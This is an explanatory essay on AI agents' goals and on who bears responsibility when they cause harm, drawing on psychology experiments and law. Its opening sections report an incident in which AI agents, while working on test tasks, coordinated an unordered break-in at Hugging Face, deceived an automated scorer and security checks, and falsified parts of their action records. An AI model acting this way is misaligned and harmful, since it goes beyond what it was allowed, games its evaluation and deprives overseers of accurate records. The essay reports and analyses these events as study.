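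This explains the coordination without assuming that the agents rebelled, but they still weren't pursuing a goal that people had assigned. OpenAI never wanted agents that value a passing score above the rules of the test, but it produced them by rewarding the score, much as training produced the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. Whether the resulting goal is the agent's own depends on whether the agent endorses it, and neither report contains evidence about that.

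The so-called sacrifices are harder to explain by an assigned goal than Fernández-Macías allows. Each agent was assigned its own task, yet some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail it, in order to get information for the others. One of them, which had a very large budget left, wrote that going ahead "forfeits our chance?" and then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen its flag, so it expected the scorer to disqualify it. That explains why it thought it had little to lose, but not why an agent whose sole aim was to pass its own test would help others pass theirs.

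A general tendency to help other agents would explain this behaviour, and training for cooperation could plausibly produce such a tendency. Imitation might also explain some of it, as in the group of agents that De Marzo and colleagues modelled. At Hugging Face, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Helping peers is still the best candidate in the record for a final goal that no operator set. A good test would be whether the agents kept helping after their operator had forbidden it, and whether they helped agents from which they could learn nothing.

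The concealment fits Fernández-Macías's account better than it first appears. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7 per cent managed to falsify some entries, though every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small trial. The reasoning they saw was about deceiving the automated scorer and sometimes automatic security checks. They found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, such as an innocuous description attached to a malicious file. If the agents had been seeking freedom, we would expect them to hide mainly from people. Nobody told them to conceal anything, so the concealment is good evidence that they chose their own means, but the end it served was still doing well on the test.

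Random variation is a weak explanation of the refusals. The agents ran on the same models but had different tasks, messages to read and amounts of time left, so a difference between two runs need not be due to chance. The few refusals that Wijk and colleagues report also don't look random. One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious data, called this malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. In a second case, an agent kept using its stolen access but held back from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks".

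In a third case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the plan because it considered the email social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get around security, and nobody sent it. The agent that vetoed the plan signed itself 38148C, and an agent of that name had also found the credentials for Hugging Face and devised the first successful way in. If they were the same agent, it objected to social engineering but helped with the break-in.

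That combination doesn't look random, but a principled objection to using other people's systems without permission would also have ruled out the break-in. More likely, developers had trained the model to avoid deceptive email, a familiar kind of wrongdoing, more thoroughly than an unfamiliar kind. Replaying the same moment with different wording would help test this.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that changing the circumstances mattered, as the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The result is preliminary, and it comes from the company with most to gain from it. If it holds up, the attack depended heavily on choices people had made about the setting, which supports the argument from the human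 share. It tells us less about goals, because a goal can be someone's own even if she acts on it only in some settings. An employee who wants more money, for example, may pad her expenses only at a firm that never checks them.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of this dispute depends on the agents' "chains of thought", the text a model generates for itself before it acts. Even without these, transcripts of actions and messages establish that people gave the agents ExploitGym tasks and never ordered an attack, that agents sent one another assignments, and roughly in what order things happened. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and the agents had falsified small parts of them. But no plausible gap would change the conclusion that nobody ordered the attack. The transcripts are less conclusive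 about motive, because the main evidence for it is what the agents wrote about themselves.

There are reasons to take that evidence seriously. The text comes before the action, and sometimes the action visibly depends on it, as when the agent that planned to send an email read the veto and dropped the plan. OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or punishing models for what they write in their chains of thought, so the models have had less reason to learn to write flattering ones. These chains of thought were not flattering. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many agents also worked on falsifying the record of what they had done, but Wijk and colleagues found no similar interest in falsifying their reasoning.

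But written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The models usually constructed some other justification for their answer.

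Because of omissions like these, we can't infer much from what agents don't write. The agents at Hugging Face wrote little about deceiving people and a lot about deceiving the scorer, but the first fact is weaker evidence than the second. An agent might also never mention imitation, even if it acted mainly because others on the message board were doing the same. The words an agent does use can mislead too. When one described a favour to its peers as "altruistic", Fernández-Macías would be right to say that the word doesn't prove concern for others. It does show that the model represented the favour as benefiting other agents and not itself, which was true.

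The table of motives adds another layer of interpretation to these texts. Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers did not have time to check the labels behind the table in detail.

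Readers can check even less, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to print thirty passages of reasoning word for word and they had to paraphrase the rest. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's own report for including almost no passages of reasoning. OpenAI's separate public post describes how the message board arose in training, but a developer's summary can't replace the transcripts as evidence of why an agent did something.

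Investigators would learn more by replaying the agents' decisions than by reading more of their reasoning. They could restart an agent just before it joined the attack and change one thing. They could credibly tell it that the scorer looked only at the flag. If the agent had intended to learn how to fool the scorer, Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it should now submit its flag and stop. They could remove the messages from other agents to see how much of its enthusiasm was imitation. Or they could delete the sentence in which it stated its reason and let it continue. If it joined as often as before, the stated reason probably didn't cause it to join.

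Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the model that mattered most, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out what agents would have done in other circumstances. The table shows that 97 of the 100 agents wrote about the scorer as they joined the attack, but without such experiments we can't tell how many would have stayed out if there had been nothing to learn.

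## Experiments on people: who gets the blame?

Most people who hear about a harmful agent decide who is to blame from a short report of what somebody asked for and what the agent did, without reading its transcripts. Psychologists study such judgements with vignettes, which are invented stories in several versions. Researchers can keep the harm the same in every version, change who set the goal or who chose the method, and see whether people assign blame differently.

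### An AI system that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system works out that the best way is to hack into bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Fifty participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each of them. The AI came out worse on every measure. Its average blame rating was 78 and Brown's was 45, a medium to large effect of 0.66 standard deviations.

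The second experiment used about 160 new participants and three versions of the story:

- *Low AI autonomy:* Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- *Medium:* Brown asks only for money, and the AI picks the method.
- *High:* Brown mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank.

The medium version adds autonomy of means, and the high version adds something close to autonomy of ends. When the AI picked the method, Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 (1.36 standard deviations) and the AI's rose from 47 to 74 (0.86). When it also set the goal, the averages hardly changed, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI. With groups of about fifty, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but not one as large as the first. Choosing the means therefore mattered much more to these participants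 than setting the goal, the opposite of what someone who thinks real autonomy begins with ends would have expected.

The fall in Brown's blame may have another cause. In the low version he is "a malicious user" who orders a crime, whereas in the medium version his request is innocent. To separate the effect of the AI's autonomy from that of Brown's request, he would have to order a theft in both versions and leave the method open in only one. The rise in the AI's blame is better evidence that autonomy matters, because the AI carries out the same hack in both versions.

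Whatever its cause, the fall in blame gives people a reason to keep their instructions vague. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes experiments in which participants could have an AI cheat for them. About half of those who taught it through examples stayed honest, but only 12 to 16 per cent of those who gave it a broad goal did.

### Reversing the roles

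In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the instruction and Brown do the hacking. The table compares the average blame with that in the matching versions of the second experiment.

| Instruction | Who gives it to whom | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get money by hacking the bank | Brown to the AI | 87 | 47 |
| Get money by hacking the bank | The AI to Brown | 57 | 87 |
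| "Generate money quickly" | Brown to the AI | 50 | 74 |
| "Generate money quickly" | The AI to Brown | 26 | 94 |

Participants held the human to a higher standard in either role. A man who hacked a bank on explicit orders got almost twice the blame of an AI that did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to depart from its instructions, which is roughly the contrast Fernández-Macías drew between human and machine obedience. But an AI that decided on the crime by itself got more blame than the man who made the innocent request.

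Carro and Lagnado summarise the pattern as blame going to whoever intended the harm, or to the human if both did. This fits the table, but they inferred the intentions from the stories and never asked participants to rate them. When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings in their own words, 26 per cent of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight, 20 per cent mentioned autonomy and 18 per cent mentioned the breaking of a norm.

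### Do people think a machine can know and want things?

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 participants directly about mental states. Participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". In half the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The outcome also varied. In half the versions, dry weather made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

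Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. They might have meant this loosely, as people do when they say that a car "knows" it needs oil. Stuart and Kneer therefore put four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants did not favour the cautious wordings for the robot. However, the story had already told them whether Jarvis knew, which weakens this test. The ratings of desire are more informative, because the story did not say whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. Participants mostly doubted that Jarvis did, but no more for the robot than for the human.

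Participants assigned blame less evenly. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than the robot whose pollution the rain had washed away, although people usually get more blame when the outcome is worse. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once somebody has been hurt, we look for a human who is *really* responsible. The evidence for the effect is weak, since one of the two comparisons behind it only just reached statistical significance and the other did not.

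### What happens when a developer enters the story

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment gave participants another human to blame. In the low-autonomy version, the AI's developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium version, the developer had not tested the system adequately, and Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

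| | Brown | The AI | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame when Brown orders the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Blame when the AI chooses to hack | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the method, the developer got the most blame of the three. Brown's blame was 36, compared with 50 in the second experiment, even though he had now also neglected to watch the AI. The AI's rating did not change significantly. Brown's blame may have been lower partly because this story, unlike the second experiment's, did not mention his political ambitions. The first experiment's story also left them out, and his blame there was 45.

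Carro and Lagnado think these results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible for what an autonomous system does. But the philosophers who worry about the gap ask whether anyone can *fairly* be held responsible, and we can't answer that by counting the people who blame the developer. The story also leaves out the difficult case, because this developer had done something wrong and so there was no gap to begin with. Experiments should test a case in which the developer ran every reasonable check, the user asked for something harmless and supervised carefully, and the system still hacked the bank.

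### Shared control of a car

An earlier set of experiments concerned mistakes that a person and a machine make together. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars with a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who can override the primary driver. Either could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story.

In some stories only one driver erred, by swerving needlessly into the pedestrian. That driver took most of the blame, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. In others both erred: the primary driver kept heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. On a combined measure of blame and causal responsibility, participants then rated the human 17 points higher than the machine in the first study and 13 points higher in the second. They rated a fully autonomous car that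 hit the pedestrian at 76, but a car that made the same mistake while a human was supposed to be supervising it at only 60. Participants thought the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain its lower ratings. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

Later work does not always find this discount. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions, in which the human and the machine acted independently. In the first two, breaking a norm increased blame equally for humans and machines. Carro and Lagnado also cite studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. Awad and colleagues' discount may therefore depend on one party having the job of correcting the other. If so, the discount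 is directly relevant to AI agents, whose operators usually have that job.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can do the same for an automated system. The person nearest to the accident takes the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

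One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The Associated Press began a report with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end.

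Awad and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since people judged the same machine error less blameworthy simply because a human supervisor was present. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, come closer to Elish's claim because they consider whether the driver could have done anything. They argue that people tend to hold the driver primarily responsible, even though drivers have trouble taking over on short notice and can't reasonably be expected to stay vigilant enough to do so.

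Carro and Lagnado's results are mostly evidence against a crumple zone. Brown was the nearest human, and when the AI chose the crime, he got less blame than either the AI or its developer. He got 87 points when he ordered the hack, but he deserved that blame, so the score isn't a sign of a crumple zone. The high-autonomy story comes closest to one, because Brown only talked about his campaign and still got 49 points, but that story contained no other human to blame.

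The experiments' results differ partly because they compare different things. Elish claims that the operator takes blame that belongs to designers and managers, so a test of her claim has to compare the operator with them and not just with the machine. Awad and colleagues merged the ratings of the car and its manufacturer into one figure. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate the developer separately, but also told them plainly what the developer had done wrong. The public had no such summary in the first weeks after Three Mile Island. If crumple zones form mainly because the operator's mistake becomes public first, a vignette that discloses everything at once will not produce one. Researchers could instead show participants an early news report, ask who is to blame, then reveal the design faults and ask again. If participants still put much of the blame on the operator, that would strongly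 support Elish's claim.

### Does calling an AI autonomous move the blame?

In Carro and Lagnado's medium version, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. Participants were therefore reacting to an AI already described as autonomous. Outside an experiment, whether an agent acted autonomously is often disputed, and the person describing it may have an interest in the answer. MJ Rathbun's operator, for instance, denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh. These experiments suggest that readers who believe such a denial will blame the operator considerably less.

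Wording alone seems to affect blame much less. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students one of two accounts of a chatbot whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one account, "Dr. A.I." tried to help and made an error. In the other, a company's program generated a dangerous recommendation. The average responsibility assigned to the AI was almost identical, at 50 and 49. Students with little experience of AI did hold it more responsible when the text presented it as an agent. Petersen and Almor also report that this framing reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, but that result depends on a statistical model that accounts for experience. The company's raw average was slightly higher with the agent wording (72) than without it (69). A thesis, *Exploring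 Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found no significant effect of describing an AI adviser in human rather than mechanical terms.

*Don't blame me* (2026) recommends interfaces that keep users from attributing moral agency to AI and help them understand how responsibility is distributed. On the evidence so far, removing human-sounding verbs would do little to achieve this. Showing users which decisions they made and which the system made would probably help more.

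Describing an AI's components in more detail can also shift blame. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment, the story described the AI as a language model, which interprets instructions and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which executes them. When the AI chose to hack the bank, Brown's blame rating was only 28, well below the 45 and 50 in the first two experiments, although he had made the same request. The tool was rated 79 and the language model 70. But the language model had turned a request for money into directions to hack accounts, as it would in a real agent. A developer who used these ratings to find the fault would start by repairing the wrong component.

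## Statutes and court rulings: responsibility without machine intention

Judges usually make defendants pay for harm because they intended it or were careless. When an AI agent has chosen a harmful method by itself, its developer and its operator may both argue that they neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this reply its best-known philosophical form. He began with ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down her house, she is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. In both cases, responsibility goes to whoever had control. Matthias argued that machines that learn while they work no longer fit this scheme:

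1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator often can't either, because the machine works too fast, juggles too many variables or has information that she lacks.
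4. Therefore, for some of the harm these machines do, there is nobody we can justly hold responsible.

He added that we will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. One of his examples is a robot dog that adjusts its own gait. It learns that galloping saves its battery, runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

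This argument does not depend on whether the robot dog has goals. The gap comes from people's lack of control, so it would be just as large if the dog had a rich mental life. The argument also does not depend much on whether the system learns while in use. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agent works, but its developer still cannot predict what the agent will do with a stranger's email.

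The obvious reply is that whoever puts an unpredictable machine among people is responsible for doing so. The manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop, but it knew that some of the robot's experiments with its gait would go badly. It could have limited the robot's speed or warned parents. Nyholm makes a similar point about dangerous equipment run by a randomising algorithm.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about lifts that learn a building's traffic. If one of them strands an executive on the 34th floor, he writes, the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also dismisses statistical predictions of the lifts' performance, because they don't guarantee that a particular lift will make no mistakes. But people can be responsible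 for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. A man who speeds past a school is responsible for endangering the children there, even though he doesn't know which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one.

The reply works less well when the risk was worth taking. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse. Suppose they tested it properly, the clinic explained its limits, and it still tells a healthy man that he has cancer. Using the program was the right decision, so there may be nobody to blame. A legislature can still make the clinic or the manufacturer compensate him without proof of fault, and Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents. But he mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility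 together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because legislators can decide who pays for a harm even when nobody is to blame.

### Does responsibility follow the goals?

A quicker answer to Matthias is that if AI agents have no goals of their own, every goal they pursue came from a person, so responsibility always stays with the people who set those goals.

This inference assumes that whoever supplied the goal of an action is responsible for it, but we don't assign responsibility that way in other cases. An employee has her own goals, yet her employer is generally liable if she carelessly injures someone while doing her job. A dog that chases a cyclist has its own reasons, but its owner may still have to pay. Conversely, a taxi passenger sets the goal of the journey, but she isn't responsible if the driver runs a red light.

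A taxi driver can take the blame himself, whereas an AI agent cannot. That gives us a reason to look for a responsible human being, but not necessarily the one who set the goal. If a driverless taxi ran a red light, we would look to the company that built or operates it, even though the passenger set the destination.

The inference helps even less when several people set parts of the goal. Suppose a developer trains a model to persist until a task is done. A letting agency runs an agent on this model and tells it to fill empty flats quickly. A landlord then asks the agent for tenants who will pay on time. The agent finds that people with gaps in their employment are slightly more likely to pay late, so it rejects them all, including many who have been ill.

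All three goals were innocent, and nobody set the goal of excluding people who had been ill. To divide the responsibility, it is more useful to ask what each party could have known and done than to trace the goals to their sources, which only identifies the three parties. The developer could have tested how its model sorts people. The agency could have reviewed the rejections. The landlord probably saw only the applicants who got through. If he had noticed the pattern and asked the agency not to correct it, he would bear more of the responsibility, even though the agent's goals would be the same.

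Holding a person responsible also requires being able to find that person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan examines two thousand years of legal personality for nonhuman entities, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In every case, she argues, the law worked through human officeholders who could be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents have practical agency without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills that role. The person who set up MJ Rathbun, for example, remained anonymous even after coming forward. Rajagopalan concludes that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

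### Objective standards in place of intent

In US law, liability for many wrongs depends on what the defendant intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) take the view that AI agents do not have intentions as human beings do. They point out that if a company replaces an employee with a program, a rule that requires intent may not apply, and the company may escape liability that it would have faced had the employee done the same thing. To prevent this, they propose that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

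They propose two techniques that courts already use for people and corporations:

- *Ascribed intention.* The court treats an actor as having intended something, whatever the actor really had in mind. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- *Objective standards of conduct.* The court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires proof that a human being acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy the program. Where the rule is already stricter, as it is for trustees and other fiduciaries, the stricter standard would apply.

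Ascribed intention is a legal device, not a theory of how agents work. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the inbox agent did not intend to startle the woman whose tutorial it criticised, because her surprise did not serve its goal. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, it did intend to startle her if her surprise was foreseeable. They can accept that result because they want to settle who pays.

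Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Suppose Alan asks a language model to list the crimes of Beth, a politician, and the model invents three. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at the company behind the model knew about the list, and they think it makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious. Under the usual rule, Beth would probably lose a suit against the company, no matter how carelessly it built the model.

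Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product with a defective design, not as a bad journalist. One company may have trained the basic model, another adapted it, and a third offered it to the public. Each would owe Beth a duty that depends on its role. Between them, they would have to choose training material carefully, build filters, test for this kind of error, keep the system up to date and warn users. A warning would not excuse a careless design. But Beth would lose her case if all three had taken reasonable care, even though the model invented the crimes.

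Alan has intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies to him if he publishes the list, with two qualifications. If he designed his prompt to get damaging material about Beth, true or not, that counts as actual malice. Because models are known to invent things, he also has to take reasonable steps to check the list before publishing it. Ayres and Balkin accept that users may one day be entitled to rely on better models.

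This approach works for several contributors because each has a duty regardless of who set the goal. The example is easier than some real cases, however, because Alan decides whether to publish. If the operator's account is true, no person made that decision for MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Ayres and Balkin would also hold people liable for supervising their AI agents carelessly, and running an agent with its own blog without reading the posts looks like a good example.

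They argue that the law should ask less of Alan, who may have made an honest mistake, than of the companies, because rules about intent exist to protect human liberty. People who fear being sued or prosecuted for every error will keep quiet about things they are entitled to say. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in Counterman v. Colorado, where it held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making online threats understood that he was frightening people. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit cannot silence it.

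But that fear can affect the company that makes the program. A company liable for careless falsehoods about politicians might have its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, and the public would lose the accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not excuse malicious defamation just because listeners wanted to hear it. That is true, but the actual malice rule exists to protect honest mistakes, and listeners benefit from that protection too. The better defence of their proposal is that a standard of *reasonable* care can take such losses into account, since a filter that blocks all discussion of politics isn't a reasonable precaution.

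Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, give evidence about machines a larger role than Ayres and Balkin do. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed new strategies. They would not make AI systems legal persons either. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their view, a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a developer, deployer, integrator or user without giving the system any status of its own. The experiments on models' goals could therefore matter in court under their approach. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would barely change if researchers proved that language models have intentions, because it mainly concerns the care that people take.

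### California's ban on one defence

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature added the section through a bill, AB 316, introduced by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her as saying that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

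The section removes a defence but does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove her case, for instance by showing that the defendant failed to take the ordinary care that Californian law already required. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. The letting agency in the earlier example could not argue in its defence that its agent produced the rule about employment gaps on its own. But it could blame the developer for a defect in the model, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the rule.

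Matthias's argument could therefore reappear in court as a dispute about foreseeability, and the outcome would depend largely on how precisely the court described the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that this agent would reject people with gaps in their employment. But anyone who knows the field could have predicted that an agent looking for reliable tenants might use some feature that disadvantages people who have been ill. Few defendants will avoid liability this way if courts ask only whether that *kind* of harm was foreseeable, but many will if courts ask about the exact chain of events.

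The section does not define "autonomously", but it defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and works out how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". "Implicit objectives" seems broad enough to cover a goal that a model picked up in training without anyone assigning it. So a Californian defendant apparently could not use this defence, whether or not the agent had goals of its own.

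### A chatbot's promise

Air Canada had tried something like the forbidden defence two years earlier in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the correct policy was on another page of the airline's website. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline offered him only a $200 coupon.

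Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

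The claim was for *negligent* misrepresentation, so nobody had to show that Air Canada or its chatbot meant to mislead him. This is the sort of objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. The decision is weak evidence of how courts would treat an AI agent, because Air Canada did not explain its argument or say what kind of program the chatbot was, and the chatbot only gave out wrong information. It is less natural to treat software as part of a company's website when it spends a night negotiating with strangers on other people's websites than when it answers questions.

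### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract?

Courts cannot settle every dispute by asking whether someone was negligent, because some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to apply one of these rules in Quoine v. B2C2, where computer programs made the deal for both sides.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. B2C2 traded there through software designed by a Mr Boonen, who had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, far above the market rate, in case there were too few orders on the platform to calculate a normal price. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems. The platform lost access to outside prices, and few orders remained. Quoine's software then forcibly closed two traders' positions by buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback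 price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. For this argument to succeed at common law, the mistake had to be about a term of the contract, and B2C2 had to have known about it. Equity has a more flexible rule, which requires that B2C2 at least should have known about the mistake and that it behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

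The majority held that when a *deterministic* program makes a contract, the knowledge that counts is the programmer's. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, so the court can trace what it did back to the programmer. The relevant period runs from when the program is written until the contract is made, in case the programmer or someone running the program learns of a mistake and lets it carry on. Without expecting programmers to foresee the future, the judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They found that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against the unexpected. They also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract, and they ruled against Quoine.

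One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what someone in Boonen's position would have thought if they had known what was happening. The answer seemed clear, because when B2C2 saw the trades the next morning, it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's method works poorly for AI agents because it looks only for a human being who knew about the mistake. Suppose that Priya tells an agent to buy her a cheap laptop and goes to bed. The agent finds one on sale for £9, records in its log that the seller must have meant £900, and buys it at once. Priya was asleep and the developer never wrote a rule about laptops, so no human knew about the mistake and the seller is bound by the sale. On Mance's test, a court could cancel the sale because anyone who learned of it would see immediately that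 something had gone wrong. A court could also attribute to Priya what her agent had recorded, much as it would if she had sent a human assistant. The trial judge had foreseen the difficulty and expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### Software that screens job applicants

Courts have long used "agent" in another sense, to mean someone who acts with a principal's authority. This is the sense that matters in Mobley v. Workday, a federal court case in California.

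*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers. American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents, and Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

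In July 2024, the court allowed this claim to proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the judge relied heavily on how much of the decision-making the software did, and found it plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, and that the federal agency that enforces these laws supported Mobley's theory.

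The alleged agent here is the company Workday, not its software, which avoids the question of whether a program can be anyone's agent in law. The more the software decides, the stronger the claim that employers handed their decisions to the company that runs it. If the software had only sorted applications for a person to read, it would have been easier to describe as a tool, and Workday would have had a better chance of escaping the case.

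Mobley's claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice hurts a protected group more than others, whatever its purpose. He therefore doesn't have to show that anyone, or anything, wanted to reject older or disabled applicants. A claim of deliberate discrimination would require proof of intent and would be much harder to bring against the maker of a screening program.

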